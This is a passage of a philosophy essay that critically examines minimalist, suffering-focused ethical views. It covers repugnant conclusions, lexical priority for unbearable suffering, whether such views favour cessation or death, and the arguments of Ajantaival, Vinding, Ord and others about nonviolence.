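The extended version allows the new lives to join an existing population. According to this version, for any number of excellent lives, any number of terrible lives and any tiny benefit, there is some existing population (possibly empty) and some number of these benefits for which adding the terrible lives and handing out the benefits is better than adding the excellent lives. Each benefit either makes one existing person slightly better off or adds one barely positive life. In the earlier example, more than 1,100,000 people would each gain one unit.

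Including existing people in the comparison extends the argument to theories that do not add up wellbeing. A view that ranks worlds by average wellbeing prefers World 1 to World 2 if nobody else exists. But suppose two million people already exist at wellbeing +50. Adding the 1,000 excellent lives gives an average of about 50.02, while adding the 10,000 terrible lives and giving each existing person one more unit of wellbeing gives about 50.25, so the average view now prefers the second option.

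Budolfson and Spears conclude, "If repugnance cannot be avoided, then it should not be." If every plausible theory has repugnant implications, those implications are no reason to prefer one theory to another.

Ajantaival replies that the first claim covers only "leading" views, which do not include minimalist ones, and that minimalist views avoid the Very Repugnant Conclusion. The second claim does not strictly apply to them either, because the formal definition requires lives with positive wellbeing. He still constructs a minimalist counterpart and concedes that some minimalists must accept it.

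In this counterpart, the tiny benefits are reductions in suffering. Adding 10,000 lives with 100 units of suffering each adds 1,000,000 units. If more than 1,000,000 other people each suffer one unit less as a result, total suffering falls, so the whole change is an improvement on a simple minimalist view. The same arithmetic leads to the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, that a world of 10,000 people in torment is better than a world of 1,000,001 people with one unit of suffering each.

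Ajantaival accepts the third claim for offsetting views but rejects it for minimalist ones. He argues that creating the terrible lives in his counterpart case at least reduces suffering, while offsetting views would also create such lives for pleasures that nobody needs.

### How a lexical view blocks the trade, and at what cost

Trading torment for mild relief depends on an Archimedean view of aggregation, on which enough of a small bad is always worse than any given amount of a large one. A lexical minimalist can refuse the trade by giving unbearable suffering priority over any amount of mild suffering. On this view, if the 10,000 new lives contain unbearable suffering and everyone else has only mild discomfort, no number of small reductions in that discomfort can justify creating those lives.

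Lexical views have their own counterpart, in which adding any number of people whose suffering is barely bearable counts as an improvement if it spares one person suffering just past the breaking point. Ajantaival notes that the benefit could also be a tiny reduction in the probability of unbearable suffering. He adds that such a view can work much like an ordinary one in practice, because nobody knows exactly where unbearable suffering will occur and people would therefore try to reduce its expected amount.

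The main theoretical difficulty comes from what Ord calls the continuity argument. He uses it against views that include happiness, but the part about suffering applies to lexical minimalism too. It ranks every degree of suffering from extreme agony down to a pinprick, with barely detectable differences between neighbours. If two hours at each level are always at least as bad as one hour at the level just above, then after 1,000 steps, 2^1,000 hours of pinpricks are at least as bad as one hour of agony. That number is enormous but finite, so agony would not have absolute priority.

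To keep that priority, a lexical view must include a break, a step at which enough of the slightly worse suffering is worse than any amount of the slightly milder suffering. Some minimalists place the break where a person can no longer bear or consent to the suffering. Ajantaival also describes views on which unbearableness comes in degrees, so that only wholly unbearable suffering takes priority over wholly bearable suffering. This makes the priority more gradual, but there must still be a break if all the comparisons have definite and consistent answers.

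### Are minimalist implications the least repugnant?

*What are minimalist views?*, a summary of Ajantaival's essays, contains the strongest version of his claim, that the conclusions minimalists face are "the least repugnant and the most plausible overall". He supports this with tables of the conclusions each kind of view implies. In the cases he chooses, offsetting views imply everything that minimalist views imply, plus further conclusions in which creating unneeded pleasure justifies unbearable suffering.

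His tables leave out a case that reverses this pattern. In it, one population is a near-perfect paradise of two million blissful people, each with one unit of mild suffering, and the other is a small hell of 10,000 people with 100 units each. An Archimedean minimalist must rank the hell as better, because it contains 1,000,000 units of suffering and the paradise contains 2,000,000. On a typical offsetting view, the paradise is better.

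Vinding answers this objection in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comparing repugnant conclusions* (2021). He points out that it affects only Archimedean versions of minimalism, and he too finds their preference for the small hell "unacceptably implausible". He also asks critics to describe the mild suffering accurately. If a person's wellbeing is usually +100, the bad moment must be below zero, say −1. A moment at +99 would be only slightly less pleasant, and a minimalist about suffering would not count it as bad.

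His main reply is a rival case, "Creating Hell to Please the Blissful". Everyone in a vast population has the maximum of 100 units of pleasure at every moment except one, when they have 99. On an Archimedean offsetting view, it would be good to add a small population of maximally hellish lives if this raised that one moment to 100 for enough people. Vinding thinks this is far worse than choosing the small hell over the paradise, because nobody in the blissful population was suffering. In a reply to the philosopher Johan Gustafsson on the Center for Reducing Suffering's website, he similarly argues that torture for the sake of tiny pleasures is more repugnant than torture to prevent tiny pains.

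Many people will agree that it is wrong to create hell to please the blissful. But Vinding's comparison with the paradise depends partly on treating each mildly unpleasant moment as having its own victim. People in the paradise might say that one bad moment hardly matters in a blissful life, and that replacing them with people in hell would help nobody.

The next table compares four views, assuming the numbers are large enough, the terrible lives contain unbearable suffering, and all other lives contain at most one unit of mild suffering. The last view accepts independent goods but holds that no amount of them, and no relief of mild suffering, can make up for unbearable suffering.

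| View | Is World 2 better than World 1? | Add terrible lives to increase bliss? | Add terrible lives to relieve mild suffering? | Is the small hell better than the paradise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offsetting, total | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Minimalist, Archimedean | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Minimalist, lexical | No | No | No | No |
| Lexical, with independent goods | No | No | No | No |

Lexical minimalism and the lexical view that accepts independent goods both avoid all four conclusions, and both have to include a break in the scale of suffering. These cases therefore give a reason to think that some suffering is too bad to offset, but no reason to deny that happiness is good in itself. Ajantaival's tables obscure this because the lexical view with goods that he examines lets enough higher pleasure make up for unbearable suffering.

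The two lexical views disagree about whether it is better to create happy people who will never affect anyone else. Ajantaival does not consider it repugnant to leave them uncreated. He argues that words such as "flourishing" make readers think of good friends and neighbours, whose value lies partly in what they do for others. To remove this influence, he isolates the happy lives, as in his black-box test, and asks readers to suppose they will forget their choice as soon as they make it.

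This is a reasonable way to test the intuition, but people who try it may still think that the happy lives would be worth creating. Ajantaival also argues that suffering plausibly has no positive counterpart and that satisfying a new preference gains nothing. Opponents reject both claims, so his ranking will not persuade them unless he first convinces them that there are no independent goods.

Ajantaival's tables also omit the case of ending a nearly perfect world, which he names in a note as a possible counterexample to his claim. He replies that, for someone who cares only about consequences and experiences, ending such a world is equivalent to never creating the experiences it would have contained.

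## Do minimalist views imply that death or an empty world would be better?

Some minimalist views do imply this, at least in theory, and Ajantaival accepts the implication for the kind of view he holds. Ajantaival (2022) says that an empty world, one without sentient beings, would be perfect. He also says that cessation, the instant and painless end of a world and everyone in it, would always be the best outcome for a world that contains something bad. But he rejects the claim that it would be right to try to empty the real world, even by force.

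These answers apply to his own narrow view, in which only the experiences that result from an act matter in judging it. He also assumes that a painful moment is equally bad whatever the rest of the life contains.

### What the narrow view concedes

An empty world and a world of completely untroubled people both score 0 on this view, and no world can score higher. Ajantaival therefore thinks that presenting emptiness as the only minimalist ideal is misleading, and needlessly divisive because far more people share the ideal of an untroubled world.

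The tie disappears if anything goes wrong. Ajantaival describes a "near-perfect paradise" with any number of blissful lives, in which one person will have one slightly bad moment. If that moment is worth −1, the paradise scores −1, and ending it beforehand scores 0. He accepts that cessation is better, all else equal, however many blissful lives it cuts short. He also remarks that such a paradise is as perfect as any world could be in practice. So, on the narrow view, it would be better, all else equal, to end any world we could realistically hope for.

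In the forum discussion of the essay, Rohin Shah said that the answers to the first two questions were simply yes. Vinding objected that an untroubled world gives no reason for cessation, and that other minimalist views answer differently. Shah replied that, for the views the essay covers, the result is "a really easy to prove theorem": if zero is the best possible score and an empty universe achieves it, nothing can be strictly better than emptying the universe forever. He agreed that it is harder to say whether this is a reason to reject the theory. Ajantaival's reply, in *All of Teo Ajantaival's Comments + Replies*, granted that the first question is not complex and said he had mainly wanted to address the worries behind it. He added that he too feels worried about endorsing the end of a near-perfect paradise, even in theory.

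### Which minimalist views escape

Minimalists who think things other than experience matter can say that ending lives itself brings about something bad, such as premature death, a violation of rights or a frustrated preference. Suppose a million people each want to go on living, with a preference of strength 100. On an antifrustrationist view like Fehige's, ending their world frustrates preferences with a total strength of 100 million, which is far worse than letting one person have a slightly bad moment.

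This protects people who already exist, but not the world itself. The view still implies that it would have been better never to create the near-perfect paradise if it contains even one frustrated preference. If the world would otherwise last for many generations, their frustrations could add up to more than 100 million units, and ending it would again be better.

Minimalists who accept duties or rights can say that it would be wrong for anyone to bring about cessation, but they may still have to accept that the outcome would be better.

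Vinding pointed out in the forum discussion that even some minimalist views about experience may avoid the implication that death would be better. Someone could hold that years of painful effort are worse if the person never reaches the goal, so ending a life partway through would make the earlier pain worse. Ajantaival excludes such views from his essay by assuming that each painful moment has a fixed disvalue.

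### The reversal test

Ajantaival suspects that much of the resistance to cessation comes from bias. People tend to prefer whatever situation already exists, and to judge harmful acts more harshly than equally harmful omissions. To correct for this, he uses the reversal test, which Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord set out in 2006. In his example, Bob opposes giving pain relief to patients who lack it. If Bob would also oppose taking it away from those patients once they had it, he is probably attached to the status quo.

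Applied to cessation, the test goes like this:

1. An outsider, whom the choice will not affect, decides at time *T* whether a world continues or ends.
2. If the outsider lets it continue, certain experiences take place after *T*. If the outsider ends it, none do.
3. Creating an identical world at *T*, where there would otherwise be nothing, leads to the same experiences after *T*.
4. For someone who cares only about the experiences that will result, letting the world continue is therefore equivalent to creating it, and ending it is equivalent to not creating it.

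The question then becomes whether anyone should create the imperfect world from nothing. The philosopher David Pearce challenges critics with the same question about the actual world, asking whether they would press a button that created an exact copy of it, with all its suffering.

A critic can reject the fourth step. People who exist have plans, attachments and usually a wish to go on living, so ending a life seems to take something from someone, which failing to create a life does not. A critic could borrow Frick's idea that our reasons to give people wellbeing are conditional on their existence, and conclude that we owe existing people a future but don't owe it to anyone to create them. Ajantaival answers that someone who denies the equivalence may not be a pure experientialist consequentialist. That is fair, but it means the test has force only for people who already accept his assumptions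 about experience and consequences.

Classical utilitarians do accept them, but they can pass the test and still oppose cessation. In another forum discussion, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell imagined creating an isolated world where everyone is extremely happy to be alive and one person once stubs a toe. Chappell thinks it absurd to call this wrong. Someone who would create that world and refuse to end it treats the two choices alike, as the test demands. Ajantaival objected that Chappell went on to ask whether to "allow" the world to exist, as though its inhabitants were already there. But Chappell's verdict comes from his belief that happiness is good in itself. A bias towards the status quo does not explain it, because he had first described the choice as one about creation.

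### Can people imagine that all else is equal?

Ajantaival also doubts that people set aside the effects of cessation when they judge it. He stipulates that everyone in the imagined world lives in a separate simulation and affects nobody else, and that the choice doesn't affect the person making it. Readers may still find the thought of a world ending more distressing than the one bad moment would be for its victim. They may also worry that favouring cessation will make them look "anti-life". Because killing in the real world usually brings fear, pain and grief, people's aversion to it may persist even when a thought experiment stipulates an instant end that nobody notices.

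These are good reasons to distrust a first reaction. They do less to explain why people would want to create Chappell's world, since nobody dies either way. Ajantaival's other explanations might still apply, because refusing to create a happy world can also feel bleak or sound anti-life. But a critic can say that refusing feels bleak because it would be a loss.

### Intense bliss with hellish cessation

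Ajantaival next defends minimalist views by arguing that offsetting views recommend something worse. In a case he calls "Intense Bliss with Hellish Cessation", the first option is a peaceful world that lasts forever, whose inhabitants are content and untroubled but feel no pleasure beyond that. The second is a world of intense bliss that ends in hell.

Suppose the bliss is worth +3 million and the hell −2 million. On an offsetting view with equal weights, the blissful world is worth +1 million and the peaceful world 0, so the blissful world is better. Giving suffering extra weight only raises the amount of bliss required to outweigh the hell. On a minimalist view, the peaceful world is better no matter how much bliss the other contains.

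Many people will find it worse to choose the hell than to end the near-perfect paradise painlessly. But this comparison does not favour minimalism over every alternative because, as with the population cases, a lexical view that includes independent goods can rule out accepting extreme suffering in exchange for bliss and also rule out ending a blissful world because of a stubbed toe.

Ajantaival also argues that every purely experientialist and consequentialist view favours cessation in some cases where that seems absurd. If a world's future pleasures and pains cancel out exactly, adding one pinprick makes the total negative, so even a classical utilitarian must prefer to end that world. The same follows if one pinprick is added to a world whose people have deep knowledge, great accomplishments and close relationships but otherwise never feel pleasure or pain.

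The second example should trouble anyone who thinks that only pleasure and pain matter. They already deny that knowledge and friendship have independent value, and a minimalist about suffering also denies that pleasure does. Still, classical utilitarians favour cessation in these cases only because the world contains no surplus of happiness. They are not committed to ending an overwhelmingly happy world because of a pinprick, which is the implication that critics of minimalism object to.

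### Does a painless death benefit the person who dies?

The same problem arises for a single life. In the forum discussion, a commenter named Mathers set aside whether anyone should commit murder and asked whether the narrow view implies that a painless murder is always good for the victim, and that a painful one is too if it hurts less than the rest of the person's life would have. Mathers gave the example of children shot by the Nazis, and found it repugnant to think that the killers had done the children a favour, even if the killing was wrong for other reasons. Only the people harmed indirectly would then count as victims of the crime.

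Vinding replied by appealing to Epicurus, whose followers hold that death cannot be bad for the person who dies. Ajantaival had likewise told another reader, Samuel Dupret, that views like his generally agree with the Epicureans about death when it is considered solely for the person's own sake. Another commenter answered that calling death harmless is very different from calling it good for someone, and survival bad. This commenter adapted Singer's example of a child drowning in a shallow pond, arguing that a passer-by who refused to help because the child's normal life would contain more suffering than the drowning would seem "deranged".

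Vinding preferred to say that death can be "less bad" rather than good, and compared it to putting down a moose that a car has hit. This wording does not remove the difficulty. If a child's remaining life contains 50 units of suffering and a painless death contains none, the narrow view still ranks the death 50 units higher for the child. Unlike the moose, which was already suffering and dying, the child may have a long and mostly happy life ahead.

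He also made three more substantial points. First, the child's life and norms of rescue both affect other people. Second, a minimalist can accept a duty to help. Third, classical utilitarianism would also favour letting the child drown, all else equal, if the rest of the child's life were slightly worse than neutral. Vinding added a case in which someone in extreme agony begs for relief. A bystander could end the agony and leave the person with an untroubled life, but if the agony continues, enough bliss will follow to outweigh it. Classical utilitarianism implies that it is better to leave the person in agony.

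That case is a serious problem for classical utilitarians, but their verdict on the drowning child applies only to lives with more bad than good. The narrow minimalist verdict applies to almost every life, because almost every life contains some further suffering. A duty to rescue would let a minimalist say that the passer-by wrongs the child, which answers part of Mathers's complaint, but a minimalist about experience still could not say that the child loses anything by dying.

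### What a life contains and what it does for others

Critics often make the more general objection that no life could be worth living on a minimalist view. Ajantaival answers by distinguishing a life's contents, which are the person's own experiences, from its roles, which are its effects on everyone else. A minimalist denies only that the contents can have positive value, and nobody lives in complete isolation. He thinks a life can be worth living for its roles, and that preventing hardship can be reason enough to endure it.

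Ajantaival applies this to an objection to Fehige's theory from the philosophers Jesper Ryberg and Gustaf Arrhenius. They point out that, on this theory, a one-year life with every preference satisfied has higher welfare than a hundred-year life with all but one satisfied. Ajantaival replies that the longer life could still be far more valuable overall because of what the person does for others. If neither life affects anyone else, he does not find it clearly counterintuitive to prefer the one-year life.

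This explains some of the reluctance to call a life worthless, since people often admire a life for what the person did for others. But the critic was asking about the value of a life to the person who lives it. Suppose a retired man lives alone on a remote island, enjoys his garden and has no further effect on anybody. Most people would say that another ten years there would be good for him. On the narrow view, those years can benefit him only by reducing his suffering, and a painless death would reduce it more. Pointing out that other people's lives have important roles does not answer the objection in his case.

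The answer also makes the worth of a life depend on its usefulness to others, which seems wrong for people too ill to do much for anyone. Minimalists who count preferences can reply more directly that someone who wants to go on living has a personal stake in it. Ajantaival cannot make that reply on his own view. He concedes the point about isolated lives but argues that it hardly matters in practice.

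### Ord's objection to minimalism in practice

Critics have long said that the question matters a great deal in practice. According to Ord, the philosopher R. N. Smart coined the name "negative utilitarianism" in a reply to Karl Popper, and argued that anyone who fully accepted the view would support destroying the world, even violently, because the suffering involved would be small compared with the suffering of everyday life. Popper answered that he had meant the reduction of suffering as a rule of thumb for public policy, not a criterion of right action.

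Ord extends the argument to ordinary decisions. If most lives have negative value, he writes, much healthcare and lifesaving does enormous harm, and the best health system would typically save as few lives as possible. Governments should then copy failed states instead of France or Germany. On this view, he adds, a mother's death would be about as good as removing all her suffering and giving her constant bliss for the rest of her life. He doubts that her family's grief could outweigh this, partly because they would grieve later anyway.

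In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"*, Vinding accuses Ord of making misleading claims about negative utilitarianism and Popper. Knutsson (2016) complains that Ord makes strong claims without caveats or references to publications that dispute them. Ajantaival argues that the absurd recommendations come from an implausibly simple form of consequentialism, not from minimalism.

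Ord's healthcare example is weak even if we consider only direct effects. Hospitals relieve a great deal of pain, and when a health system fails, people suffer from untreated illness before they die. His point about lifesaving is stronger, because some patients will go on to suffer more than they prevent, and a minimalist needs a reason to save them too. Ajantaival answers that norms of protecting life prevent so much suffering overall that they often justify protecting even these lives.

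### Which reasons hold whatever the effects?

Ajantaival offers many reasons against killing, but they do not all have the same force, and most are not available to the narrow view.

| Reason not to kill | Who can give it | Could the expected effects override it? |
|---|---|---|
| A duty not to kill, or a right to life | Minimalists who accept duties or rights | Not if the duty or right is absolute |
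| A virtuous person would not do it | Minimalists who accept virtue ethics | Not directly |
| Murder or premature death is bad in itself | Consequentialists who count bads other than suffering | Yes, if killing would prevent enough other bads |
| Norms against killing prevent suffering | All minimalists who care about suffering | Yes, in principle |

A minimalist who accepts duties still has to choose them carefully. One forum critic argued that if there are no positive goods, painlessly killing a homeless woman in her sleep does her no harm, so a duty to do no harm would not forbid it. Ajantaival replied that the critic had read his essay as if it were mainly about negative utilitarianism, although it also covers many other views. But the critic is right that this duty would not be enough for someone who thinks only suffering is harmful. A right to autonomy, which Ajantaival also mentions,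 would protect the woman whether or not death harms her.

Ajantaival's own view allows him to appeal only to effects. He first argues that consequentialists should reduce expected suffering across all of time rather than aim at a perfect final state. A plan to empty the world might fail and leave it more violent. Suppose such a plan had a 1% chance of preventing 1,000 units of suffering and a 99% chance of causing 50. In expectation, it would prevent 10 units and cause 49.5.

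Ajantaival thinks people are too easily drawn to complete solutions. He cites an experiment by D. M. Bartels in which people preferred helping 225 of 300 individuals to helping 230 of 920, though most agreed on reflection that the larger number should count for more. Ending all suffering on Earth may have the same misleading appeal if far more suffering could one day exist elsewhere.

Even a successful attempt might not reduce suffering overall, for several reasons that Ajantaival repeats from Knutsson. If only humans died, there would be more room for wild animals that suffer, and nobody left who might help them. If all sentient life on Earth died, it could evolve again. Another civilisation might spread through space and cause more suffering than humanity would have. A humanity able and willing to end suffering on Earth might be able to prevent it elsewhere too.

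Ajantaival follows an anonymous *Negative Utilitarianism FAQ* from 2015 in holding that the difference between no future and a decent one is much smaller than the difference between a decent future and one that goes terribly wrong. With invented figures, no future might score 0, a decent one −10 and a terrible one −10,000. People who disagree about the smaller difference can still all want to avoid the terrible future, and Ajantaival thinks they are much more likely to succeed if they cooperate. A group that tried to end the world would make enemies of almost everyone and increase the risk of conflict, which could lead to one of the worst futures.

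He therefore recommends "pragmatically absolute" nonviolence. People easily convince themselves that their own case is a justified exception, so he wants minimalists to make the rule part of their character instead of calculating its benefits each time. In *Positive roles of life and experience in suffering-focused ethics*, Ajantaival (2021) makes a similar case for autonomy, arguing that forceful control invites abuse and backlash, while the freedom to organise and speak out lets people resist harmful uses of power. He also writes that suffering-focused views do not mean that people should give up on their lives when they suffer a lot. Wellbeing, rest and friendship help people cope with their own difficulties and keep helping others.

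This is a strong case against violence in realistic situations, because nobody can predict the long-term effects of a drastic act with much confidence. But it depends on facts that could have been different. If an agent knew that painlessly ending the world would prevent more suffering than any alternative, there would be no further objection on the narrow view. Classical utilitarians face a similar problem with killing one person to increase total happiness, and they too usually justify strict rules by their effects.

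Chappell nevertheless thinks that minimalism is the more dangerous theory to promote, because a reckless believer could commit mass murder much more easily than create the happy population that classical utilitarianism would require to justify it. Ajantaival answers that people could also commit violence in the hope of increasing happiness, and cites Popper's argument that the promise of a future utopia has encouraged people to accept misery in the present. He adds that minimalists can justify hurting someone only to prevent greater hurt, while offsetting views also allow it for the sake of additional goods. Neither offers evidence about how people who hold these theories behave.
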